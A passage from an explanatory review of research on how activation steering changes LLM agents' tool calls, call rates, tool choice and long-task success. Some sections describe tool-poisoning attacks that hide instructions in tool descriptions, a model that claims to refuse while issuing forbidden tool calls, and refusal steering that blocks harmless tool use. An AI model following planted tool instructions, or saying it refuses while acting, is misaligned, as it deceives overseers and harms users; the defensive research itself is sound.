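Steering at a strength of +8 raised the number of unsafe runs by Qwen3.5-9B from 114 to 270 out of 400. The model could clearly still write calls that parsed and ran, even though random vectors at the same strength had lowered its BFCL score by 11 to 19 points.

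At a steering strength of −4, unsafe runs by Llama-3.1-8B fell from 238 to 167. This drop is harder to interpret because the agent may have become either safer or worse at using tools. Harmless tasks in the same environments would have helped to distinguish the two, but the study didn't include any. For Ministral-3-8B, steering away from harmful calls made no clear difference (133 unsafe runs against 125).

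### Why do the results differ so much?

Nobody has repeated Panahi's experiment while changing one factor at a time, so any answer is partly a guess.

Model size is the most obvious difference, since Panahi's model has about a sixteenth as many parameters as the smallest one in PRISM. Size may well help, but larger models don't always do better. The shuffled-label vector lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 25 points and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's by only 16. Weak JSON skills don't explain Panahi's result, since the fully trained model started at 96.6% and still fell to 36.8%.

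The length of the output matters too. A list of four personal details in Panahi's format needs 57 brackets, quotation marks, colons and commas. If that is a typical answer and each mark fails independently, a validity rate of 86.8% means the model gets about 0.25% of the marks wrong, and 24.4% means about 2.4%. The refund call for order A-1047 has only 22 marks, so at the same error rates its validity would fall from 95% to 58%. Shorter calls would make the damage look smaller, but it would still be far greater than anything in PRISM's main results.

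The vectors also differ in what they capture. Panahi's bad examples mixed broken JSON with wrong details, and JSON can break in many ways, so averaging over them may produce a direction that has little to do with valid syntax. Xiong and colleagues used a cleaner contrast, with pairs that differed only in the instruction.

Strength is probably a larger factor. Panahi added a raw vector of unreported length at four layers in a row, so its effects accumulated. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered at every token position with a vector that makes a model call tools more or less often. Qwen3-4B's calls stayed well formed at strengths from −2 to +2, and malformed ones began to appear at +3. At high positive strengths, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b began to call tools that didn't exist. Chen and colleagues count a call as malformed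 when it names no recognised tool, so they would miss errors such as a text value where the schema requires a number. An agent's calls could therefore start to break at strengths below +3.

Where steering is applied probably matters too. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered only the last prompt token, and some of their models still wrote arguments that fit the new tool's schema after steering switched the tool.

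PRISM also excluded settings that lost more than 5 points in validation, which would have ruled out Panahi's setting, with its loss of 62. Panahi's result is closer to what can happen when nobody screens the steering strength, while PRISM's main results show how much damage remains after screening. The unscreened Qwen controls fall in between, with losses of up to 25 points. Strength and selection therefore plausibly explain much of the gap, and the tiny model and poor vector may explain the rest.

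### What about tone vectors?

None of these experiments shows whether the warmth vector in the shop's agent would break JSON or function-call syntax. No published study seems to have tested a tone or persona vector on single function calls. Studies of these vectors usually test other skills. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) steers the persona of Qwen 3 32B and measures the side effects on instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional understanding. Its instruction-following test, IFEval, includes some requests for JSON but no tools or schemas.

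Results on another task suggest that steering could do some damage to call syntax. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steering Llama-8B to sound humorous cut its accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions from 66.1% to 32.2%, and steering it to sound emotional cut accuracy to 33.3%. Its answers also became less coherent. Some other styles did much less harm, such as "diplomatic" steering, which left accuracy at 60.8%. A model that can no longer answer a multiple-choice question coherently is unlikely to write reliable function calls, but a gentler steering vector might do little damage.

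A vector can also break an output format unrelated to its purpose. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tried to change how much risk a model takes, using a vector meant to separate realized from unrealized gains and losses. The prompt asked for exactly two integers. In a "non-trivial fraction" of cases, the steered model left one out or added text that made the answer ambiguous. Most of these failures came from one set of prompts, so the prompt's wording seems to matter as well as the vector.

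Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of steering tone inside structured output in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B to make one text field in a JSON object more positive and another more negative. In the example they print, the object still followed its schema, and a third field, which the model had to copy, was unchanged. After training on a few example completions, their method computes a new steering strength at every token and layer from the current activation. It can therefore learn to steer less at a bracket than at an adjective, which the shop's fixed warmth vector can't do.

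## Does steering change whether the agent calls a tool and which one it picks?

Steering can make an agent call tools almost always or almost never, and it can switch a call from one tool to another. Parsers don't catch these failures, because a missing call leaves nothing to parse and a call to the wrong tool can still be well formed.

Even without steering, models misjudge when to call a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic and factual questions to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By this measure, the models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual ones. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call 38.2%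 of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B skipped a necessary one 39.0% of the time. A steering vector that raises the call rate could help Llama-3.2-3B and harm Qwen3-8B, so a change in the rate doesn't by itself show damage.

### Acting or asking the user

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B with vectors for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. These are closer to tone vectors than the safety and JSON vectors are, though none of them is a tone vector.

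To build each vector, Yap ran the model on pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out the trait and one meant to suppress it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features of which only a few are active at once, converted the activations into features. Yap then fitted a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum told the two kinds of prompt apart. With $w$ for these weights and $W$ for the matrix that turns features back into activations, the steering vector is

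$$v = W^{\top} w$$

The agent had five tools, which let it run code, search the web, read a file, write a file or ask the user a question. Yap ran 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, one of them unsteered, for 1,800 runs. Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user, and it made no call in 38% of scenarios.

The table gives averages per scenario for three of the vectors, added at every token. Steering only during decoding had no clear effect. "Other calls" are calls to any tool except the one that asks the user.

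| Vector and strength | Questions to the user | Other calls | Scenarios with no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy, α = 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy, α = 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy, α = 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy, α = 5 or 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Tool use, α = 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use, α = 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use, α = 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |
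| Deference, α = 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Deference, α = 2 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |
| Deference, α = 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

The autonomy vector worked at strengths of 2 and 3, but by 5 the agent had stopped calling tools altogether. With the tool-use vector at a strength of 2, calls other than questions rose nearly fivefold, yet the share of scenarios without any call also rose, from 38% to 58%. In scenarios where the agent still made calls, it averaged about 4.3, up from 2.2 before steering, so an average call rate across all scenarios would not show this split.

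At a strength of 3, the tool-use vector produced 4.26 calls per scenario, and 88% of them were web searches. Yap describes this as a new, stable mode of behaviour, but a few extreme runs probably inflate the average. The rise in other calls is only 0.39 standard deviations, which implies a spread of about 13 calls around a mean of 4, so at least one scenario must have contained dozens of calls.

The deference vector made the agent ask fewer questions and act more, the opposite of what its name suggests. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly shifted the same tendency, which is whether the agent acts or asks the user. The vectors point in nearly unrelated directions, but most act at different layers, so their directions are hard to compare.

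Two problems weaken the case for a single tendency. First, Yap's autonomy score gives full marks to any scenario in which the agent asks the user no questions, even if it does nothing. The persistence and risk vectors raised this score more than the autonomy vector did, mostly because the agent stopped asking questions and did little else instead. Second, Yap ran no random-vector control, so some of the drop in questions may come from the size of the perturbation rather than its direction. The autonomy vector's effect is harder to explain that way, because running code rose from 0% to 48% of the agent's calls.

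Yap counted calls but did not measure task success, so the 2.10 calls could have been useful or wasted. A scenario with no call could have ended in a direct answer, a garbled call or nonsense. For the shop, the worry is that the agent stops asking which of two orders the customer means and writes a valid refund call, possibly for the wrong order.

### Turning the call rate up or down

To build their call-rate vector, Chen and colleagues ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model's reply would open with a tool call. They then subtracted the average activation for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. Steering with this vector began to break calls at a strength of +3.

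With this vector, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of questions at strength 0 and 82% at +2. At −2, all five tested models stopped calling tools. The extra calls in Qwen3-4B mostly went to a suitable tool. At +2, it used search for all of its calls on factual questions, the calculator for 99% of those on arithmetic, and Python for 90% of those on string and date problems.

More calls also improved accuracy, at least on factual questions, where it rose from 29% to 56% with a working search tool and about 1.1 searches per question. But Chen and colleagues took these questions from the tenth of their source that covers the least popular subjects, where a search is most likely to help. The gain would be smaller on questions the model can already answer.

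The vector controls tool calls in general, including calls to tools that were not used to build it. At strength −2, it sharply lowered the probability of opening a call to an email tool, which the prompt described as irreversible. If positive strengths also affect other tools, a vector that makes the shop's agent more likely to look up orders would also make it more likely to issue refunds. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) also reports a tool-call direction that works on new tasks and interfaces, and describes features that suppress calls.

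The same team had earlier tried a much narrower edit in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026). They had models put each step of their work under a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search", and applied the steering vector only at the marker that opens a heading, just before the model writes the type of step. The vector was the average activation at reasoning headings minus the average at tool headings, so adding it discouraged tool use.

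This table shows average calls per question and accuracy, unsteered → steered, on maths problems and on questions that need up-to-date information.

| Model | Maths: calls | Maths: accuracy | Time-sensitive: calls | Time-sensitive: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% |
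| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% |

In maths, four of the five models lost less than 5 points while making far fewer calls, so many of the calls they dropped were probably unnecessary. On time-sensitive questions, every model lost 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to skipped searches, which the models needed because the answers weren't in their weights.

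Fewer searches can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points while searching as often as before, and Llama-3.1-70B lost 14 points while making only 0.18 fewer searches per question. Ablating the same direction increased tool use, but accuracy still fell. Llama-3.1-8B's calls rose from 2.05 to 3.87 per time-sensitive question, and its accuracy dropped to 44%, close to the 45% it scored when the vector suppressed calls. In all five models, accuracy on these questions differed by at most 2 points between the two edits. Both edits therefore probably damage something besides the decision to search, perhaps the wording of the query or the use of the results. A random vector of the same length would have helped test this, but the experiment used one only on maths.

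Ablation can increase tool use. The likely reason, according to *Tunable Tool-Call Rates*, is that zero isn't a neutral value for an activation. In Gemma-4-E4B, the usual component along the call-rate direction was negative, so setting it to zero moved it 1.3 standard deviations towards calling, and the call rate rose from 37% to 90%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the heading vector merely blocked the word "Code". They gave Llama-3.1-8B the maths problems again, but had it write each action as JSON, with no headings. The heading vector still removed 63.9% of calls, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 33.0% to 32.5%. A vector built from the JSON format itself removed more calls (72.9%), but accuracy fell to 1.0% because the model wrote malformed output.

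### Correcting a habit of over-calling

Steering can also be used to counter a known bias. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six small models that call tools too readily. Its main benchmark, When2Call, mixes requests that need a call with requests where calling is wrong, for example because the user left out a required detail. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice on 96.5% of the requests that needed a call but only 37.6% of the others.

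They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active when a model called a tool, and others that were more active when it asked for information. With $m$ for the average activity of the call features minus that of the no-call features, they fitted the probability of a call as

$$P(\text{call}\mid m) = \sigma(\beta m + \beta_0)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the model had no bias, $\beta_0$ would be zero and a tie between the two sets of features would give a 50% chance of a call. For Qwen3.5-4B, $\beta$ is about 4.0 and $\beta_0$ about 2.1, so a tie gives an 89% chance. Shifting $m$ by

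$$\delta = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}$$

cancels the bias, since $\beta(m+\delta)+\beta_0 = \beta m$. For this model the shift is about −0.53. The steering vector lowers the call features and raises the no-call features by enough to produce it, at least approximately. The size of the correction therefore comes from the measured bias, whereas most steering studies choose a strength by trial.

| Model | Correct when a call is needed | Correct when no call is needed | Overall |
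|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% → 91.8% | 37.8% → 51.1% | 69.8% → 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 91.7% | 37.6% → 54.6% | 69.9% → 75.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7% → 86.7% | 34.7% → 45.9% | 66.0% → 68.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 41.7% → 45.8% | 69.3% → 70.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2% → 99.2% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 57.1% → 57.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6% → 89.8% | 2.3% → 9.4% | 55.2% → 53.6% |

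The correction helped the Qwen and Ministral models, although each lost 2 to 5 points on requests that needed a call. It did not help Gemma-3-4B and made Gemma-3-1B worse overall. An instruction to ask for missing details prevented far more unnecessary calls, but it cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on necessary calls by 29 points.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the remaining calls were correct, which a call rate doesn't measure. Excluding Gemma-3-1B, steering kept 95.7% of the calls on requests that needed one, and the accuracy of their function names and arguments fell by only 0.27 points on average. This is good evidence that a carefully scaled vector can change how often a model calls a tool without making the calls much less accurate. But all the tests used single requests, so they don't show whether an agent would refrain from calling tools at the right moments during a longer task.

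### Switching one tool for another

Wu and colleagues steered which tool the model chose. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. To move the model from one tool to another, they added $\alpha$ times the difference between the two tools' averages. In the main test, they did this once, at the last layer and the last prompt token, with $\alpha = 0.7$. This test used 15 made-up tools, which gave 210 ordered pairs. A switch counted only if the model wrote the target tool's full name. The second test in the table used 30 pairs of real APIs from the ToolBench benchmark.

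| Model | Switched, made-up tools | Switched, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 45% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 69% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73% | 23% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 78% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 33% |

Within the Gemma and Qwen 3 families, larger models switched tools more often, but the switch rate also depended on the family. An earlier version of the paper reported rates of 93% to 100% for models with 4 billion parameters or more. The revised rates are lower at least partly because it is harder to make a model produce the full name of the target tool. Four of the made-up tools have names that begin with `get`, and an edit at the last layer directly affects only the first token of the name. Steering a weather request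 towards `get_news` therefore produced `get`, which the model then completed as `get_weather`. Steering never switched the model between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`.

After a successful switch, some models wrote arguments that suited the new tool. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B from translation to music on the request "Translate hello to French", the model generated a call for a song called "hello". Steering the same request to a calculator produced the expression `translate('hello', 'fr')`. Both calls use the right argument name for the new tool, but neither is useful. Supplying the new tool's name without steering had a similar effect on the arguments, so the vector may only need to change the name. In the shop, a switch from `refund_order` to `issue_voucher` could produce a well-formed call for a £38.50 voucher.

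Random vectors of the same length rarely changed the tool, switching at most 3 of the 210 pairs. This doesn't rule out accidental switches from a tone vector, because the test made a single edit at one token and a tone vector usually acts on many. A vector may also have no visible effect until its strength crosses a threshold. When Wu and colleagues gradually moved activations from one tool's average towards another's, the call flipped in a single step.

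### Refusing in words while making the call

An agent's message and its tool call can contradict each other. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a leading model that received a manipulative request about pharmaceutical data. The model replied that it "must follow data protection protocols", which a check of the text alone would record as a refusal, but in the same response it called two tools with forbidden arguments.

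In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave harmful requests and a tool that fetches a web page to seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In 33.6% of the requests where a model called the tool, the model also refused in writing in the same turn.

Nawal and colleagues then made a steering vector from refusals and compliant answers in ordinary text, with no tool present, and measured its effect on tool calls. Compared with a random vector, it lowered the call rate by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison was uninformative in the other three models. They chose the steering strength for each model in an exploratory way, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Checking only Qwen2.5-7B's written refusals could miss the increase in tool calls.

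Counting only tool calls can also be misleading. Without steering, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it answered another 59.5% harmfully with no tool call.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, also tested refusal vectors on harmless tool use. They gave five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters matched versions of each request, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when tools were available. The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so the wording may account for some of these unsafe calls.

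Steering towards refusal reduced unsafe calls, largely by reducing calls of every kind. At the highest strength that kept Qwen3-14B coherent, the rate of unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24%, while tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones. Steering did little to make the remaining calls safer. Wherever a steered model still called a tool on more than a tenth of the harmful prompts, over half of those calls were unsafe.

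A better vector might have a larger effect. Removing the refusal direction should make a model refuse less in chat, but it made Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B refuse more, so the direction clearly didn't isolate refusal in those models. Steering at low strength also had a better trade-off in one case, cutting Mistral-7B's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without changing its harmless tool use.

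## Does a steered agent still finish long tasks?

Small error rates compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 independent steps without error 67% of the time, and at 95% per step that falls to 36%. Real tasks can be much longer. The coding tasks in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) took agents from 10 to more than 200 turns.

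These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because agents can notice and repair mistakes. With $p$ for the chance that a step goes right, $r$ for the chance that the agent repairs a step that went wrong, and $n$ for the number of steps, the chance of finishing is

$$P(\text{done}) = \big(p + r(1-p)\big)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ = 95% and repairs a share $r$ = 60% of its errors finishes 67% of 20-step tasks. If steering cut $r$ to 20% without changing $p$, the agent would finish only 44%. Tests of single calls can't detect this damage because they don't measure whether the agent repairs its errors.

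### Drift over many turns

Steps in a steered conversation aren't independent, because the text and any cached keys and values from earlier steered turns carry over into later ones.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards a concept for 20 turns of ordinary chat and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept. With contrastive activation addition, the method behind the shop's warmth vector, that share fell from 36% on the first turn to 10% on the last because the model got stuck repeating itself. It fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with the paper's own steering method. All the steering methods used settings chosen on the first turn, so a strength that works for one reply may be too high over 20 turns.

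*Improving Activation Steering* reports a similar problem with persona vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average coherence fell by 18.6 with standard residual-stream steering and by 1.9 with a method that makes smaller edits inside attention. Neither experiment involved tools, but an agent that starts repeating itself will probably run out of turns before it finishes.

A vector's effect can also change in a long prompt. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* built a tool-call vector for Qwen3-8B from short coding requests, where subtracting it removed every call. It then applied the vector to conversations from τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector there removed only 36.7% of calls, but adding it had a stronger effect than on the coding requests. It raised the model's raw score for opening a call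 by 19.4, compared with 7.4 before, and turned 70% of text replies into calls. The test measured only how the next reply opened, so it doesn't show whether the customer's problem got solved.

### Deciding once and carrying on

*RealControlBench*, released in October 2026, tests whether steering helps an agent decide how to respond to a request and then complete it. The agent must choose whether to call a tool, ask for a missing detail, or explain that no available tool can do the job. A shop's agent, for example, should ask for the order number if the customer hasn't given one, and say so if it has no refund tool.

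The benchmark has a separate vector for each tool decision and none for tone. Each vector comes from 2,700 pairs of responses. The two responses in a pair answer the same request with the same tools, but only one makes the target decision.

The single-turn track has 600 requests, 200 for each decision. In the 400 where the agent should ask or decline, a scripted second message supplies the missing detail or tool. The follow-up counts as a success only if the agent first made the right decision and then wrote a valid call.

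The multi-turn track uses 600 of BFCL's multi-turn conversations. In one conversation, an earlier search has found two draft files, and the user asks for a copy of "a file" without saying which. The agent should ask which file the user means, wait for the answer, change to the right folder and make the copy. A conversation succeeds only if it passes BFCL's checks and the judging model's check on any turn BFCL skips.

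Each cell in the table gives the success rates, in percent, for the first decision, the follow-up and the whole conversation, in that order. CAA is contrastive activation addition. PCA uses the main direction in which the activations vary, and LAT uses the main direction in which the paired differences vary. The linear probe uses the weights of a classifier, ITI shifts selected attention heads, and SAE uses one sparse-autoencoder feature.

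| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.0 / 13.0 / 8.3 | 25.7 / 2.0 / 3.0 | 38.7 / 20.5 / 0.5 |
| Written instruction | 40.5 / 24.5 / 9.5 | 41.0 / 20.8 / 4.7 | 65.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 |
| CAA | 41.3 / 18.3 / 10.0 | 25.8 / 2.3 / 6.3 | 44.3 / 25.3 / 1.2 |
| PCA | 42.0 / 16.3 / 9.5 | 29.2 / 4.0 / 5.7 | 44.2 / 25.8 / 1.0 |
| LAT | 40.3 / 18.0 / 10.5 | 26.3 / 2.0 / 5.5 | 44.8 / 26.5 / 1.2 |
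| Linear probe | 41.0 / 17.5 / 9.8 | 25.8 / 1.8 / 7.0 | 39.5 / 21.3 / 0.8 |
| ITI | 32.8 / 14.3 / 8.2 | 25.5 / 2.3 / 3.3 | 44.8 / 21.3 / 0.7 |
| SAE | Not tested | Not tested | 46.3 / 24.0 / 1.2 |

On Qwen3-8B, the PCA vector scored higher than the written instruction on the first decision (42.00% vs. 40.50%) but lower on the follow-up (16.25% vs. 24.50%). The first gap is only 9 requests out of 600 and could easily be chance, but the second is 33 out of 400, which is much less likely to be. The written instruction had the best follow-up score on all three models, though most of the vectors still did better than no steering.

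A likely reason is that the same vector stays on during the second message. A vector that pushes the agent to ask questions keeps doing so after the customer has answered and the agent should make the call. A written instruction also stays in the prompt, but the model can interpret it in light of the new message. Alternatively, the PCA vector might have improved results on the 200 requests that simply needed a call and worsened them on the rest. Those 200 requests count toward the decision score but not the follow-up score.

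Steering can work across both messages. In one example, the user left out a stock symbol that the request needed. Without steering, Qwen3-8B called the tool with AAPL. When steered with the PCA vector for asking, it asked for the symbol and then used the user's answer, TSLA.

In the multi-turn track, the best vector for each model beat the written instruction, but by only 6 conversations out of 600 on Qwen, 14 on Llama and 1 on Gemma. The clearest gain over no steering was on Llama, where the linear probe raised completed conversations from 18 to 42, and CAA, PCA and LAT also helped. Qwen's gain from 50 to 63 is less convincing because many BFCL verdicts change between runs of the same model.

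Steering didn't reduce completion here, but the test was unlikely to reveal damage. Gemma completed only 3 conversations without steering, so that number had little room to fall. The benchmark also matched the vector to the conversation, using the vector for asking wherever a detail was missing, but a real shop wouldn't know in advance which vector a customer needs. Each residual-stream method also had 15 combinations of layer and strength, and the tool-use data include no separate set for choosing among them. If the table shows the best of the 15, it overstates how well steering works.

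*RealControlBench* found much clearer harm outside tool use. A CAA vector meant to shorten reasoning cut the length of Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning on maths problems by 19% and lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 30.6%. A written instruction to be brief cut the length more, by 30%, but lowered accuracy only to 47.2%. The vector evidently removed steps that the model needed, which would be a serious problem in an agent that has to work out what to do next.

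### Coding and terminal agents that improved

In other experiments, steering raised task success. In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for three smaller open models from the transcripts of a stronger one, GPT-5.6-sol, which attempted each task four times. For tasks where GPT-5.6-sol had both succeeded and failed, they replayed the transcripts through the smaller model. They matched similar moments in the successful and failed runs and compared how the smaller model's activations changed between receiving feedback and responding to it. They used the average difference as the vector.

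The steering vector was added once before each response, at the last prompt token, and not during decoding. It therefore never acted directly on a tool call's tokens after the first.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.7% → 39.3% | 18.0% → 22.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.2% → 25.8% | 22.4% → 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% → 10.1% | 7.8% → 12.0% |

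Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line, so the gains of 5.62 to 6.74 points amount to five or six more tasks completed per model. Any one of these gains could be luck, but all six comparisons in the table went the same way. Steered Qwen3.6-27B also needed fewer steps, so errors had fewer chances to compound. It took 13.9 rounds per task instead of 23.3 and made 27.9 tool calls instead of 47.9.

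The main weakness is that Du and colleagues built the vectors from the same benchmarks they tested on. For Qwen's Terminal-Bench vector, they used 124 transcripts from 33 of the 89 tasks. The vector could therefore carry information that helps with those tasks, and its effect on new ones is unknown. They also didn't compare their vectors against a random vector. The results do show that an agent can finish long tasks while a vector acts on it before every response.

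Luan and colleagues tested TACT, a method another team designed to stop coding agents from overthinking or overacting. It tracks the model's activations along two directions, one for each habit. With $z$ for the position along a direction, measured in standard deviations from the usual value, the capping version of TACT replaces $z$ with

$$z' = \min\big(k, \max(-k, z)\big)$$

With $k = 2$, an activation 3 standard deviations out moves back to 2, and one at 1.5 doesn't change. A second version uses a strength setting to move the activation part of the way back to the boundary or past it. Neither version changes ordinary activations, but the shop's warmth vector does.

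In Luan and colleagues' reproduction with Qwen3.5-27B, capping raised success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, from 55.0% to 62.0%, and the second version raised it to 57.0%. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, capping raised success from 28.1% to 32.6% (four more tasks), and the second version raised it to 30.3% (two more tasks).

The SWE-bench gain may be less certain than it looks. Luan and colleagues say the benchmark has 500 tasks, but all seven success rates they report for it are whole percentages. This would be very unlikely if they had run all 500 tasks, but guaranteed if they had run 100. With 100 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 7-point gain could be chance.

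They also ran four SWE-bench tasks at five strengths of the second version. One task succeeded at every strength and one at none. A third succeeded at 0.25, 0.5 and 2.0 but failed at 1.0 and 1.5, and the fourth succeeded only at 1.5. They conclude that no single strength suits every task. But each combination was run only once, so the pattern could just as well come from ordinary variation between runs. Better evidence is that choosing among eight settings at every turn raised success to 65.0% on SWE-bench and 34.8% on Terminal-Bench, although these gains over fixed capping are small too.

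### Poisoned tool descriptions

An agent can also fail a long task because it follows the wrong instructions. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, and they compete with the user's request. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* tested several kinds of steering against such attacks on Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode.

Fixed vectors substantially changed how often the attacks worked, and not only by making the model refuse more. A difference-of-averages vector often made the attack less prominent in the model's reasoning. A vector filtered through a sparse autoencoder often broke self-reinforcing loops in the reasoning. Although steering started loops in the 20-turn chats, it can also end them.

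Either effect could cause problems on ordinary tasks. For example, a genuine tool description might include an instruction for the shop's agent to check the returns policy before issuing a refund. A vector that makes an attacker's instructions less prominent could also make this legitimate instruction less prominent. The study reports its results as resistance to attack, and concludes that such results should be accompanied by tests on harmless tasks.

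### Does steering damage planning?

Most of this evidence consists of task outcomes. An agent might fail a task because it planned badly, wrote a bad call or misread a result, and a success rate doesn't show which. The tool calls that Bonás and colleagues executed and the call counts from Yap don't show how an agent planned either.

An early experiment tested one part of planning, deciding when to stop gathering information. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had Mixtral-8x7B choose repeatedly between two buttons with random payoffs. The unsteered agent settled on one button after a few presses, even when both paid the same on average. Their steering vector averaged the activations recorded just before each choice, weighted by how undecided the agent was. Adding it at every generated token made the agent keep trying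 both buttons and express more uncertainty in its written thoughts. Raising the sampling temperature didn't have this effect.

However, their setup would have hidden most damage to the output format, because they generated 25 completions per round and picked an action from the valid ones. Even if steering had made a third of completions unreadable, almost every round would still have had a valid action.

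No published study seems to have tested an agent steered with a tone or persona vector on SWE-bench or τ-bench. The closest evidence comes from *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which steered a Qwen3-8B agent with emotion vectors and included measurements of its plans. The steering ranged from −10 to 10 on three scales: valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). The agent had a planner, an executor that carried out the plan, and a decider that checked plans and chose the final answer. It was tested on three task sets, including HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions, and GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

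Moderate settings worked best, and performance fell towards both ends of each scale. The share of plans that could be executed peaked at a valence of −3, where it was 33.2% higher than at neutral. Overall task success peaked at a valence of −3 (a 16.0% gain), an arousal of +3 (16.7%) and a dominance of +3 (28.0%). These appear to be relative changes, since elsewhere in the paper a rise from 57.5% to 60.7% is reported as a 5.6% improvement.

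The losses at other settings were much larger. Along the valence scale, the gap between the best and worst success rates was 145.2% of the average rate. If the agent averaged 20%, the gap would be 29 percentage points. The executor changed least, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its work being mainly objective tool use. Emotion therefore affected this agent's planning and judgment more than its execution of the plan.

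The shop's warmth vector would probably push towards positive valence. On the valence scale, the agent revised its plans least often at +6, 23.2% less than at neutral. A very cheerful agent might therefore stick with a plan to refund an order even after a tool result shows that the order was never paid for. The agent could also have revised less because its first plans needed less fixing, but this is less likely because the share of executable plans was highest at −3.

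Sun and colleagues' planning results come from one model, and they compared the emotion features with random ones only on logic questions, not on planning. The decider also checked whether plans were feasible. If its verdicts determined which plans counted as executable, steering may have changed how plans were judged as well as the plans themselves.

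## Why does a vector meant for tone or safety disturb a tool call?

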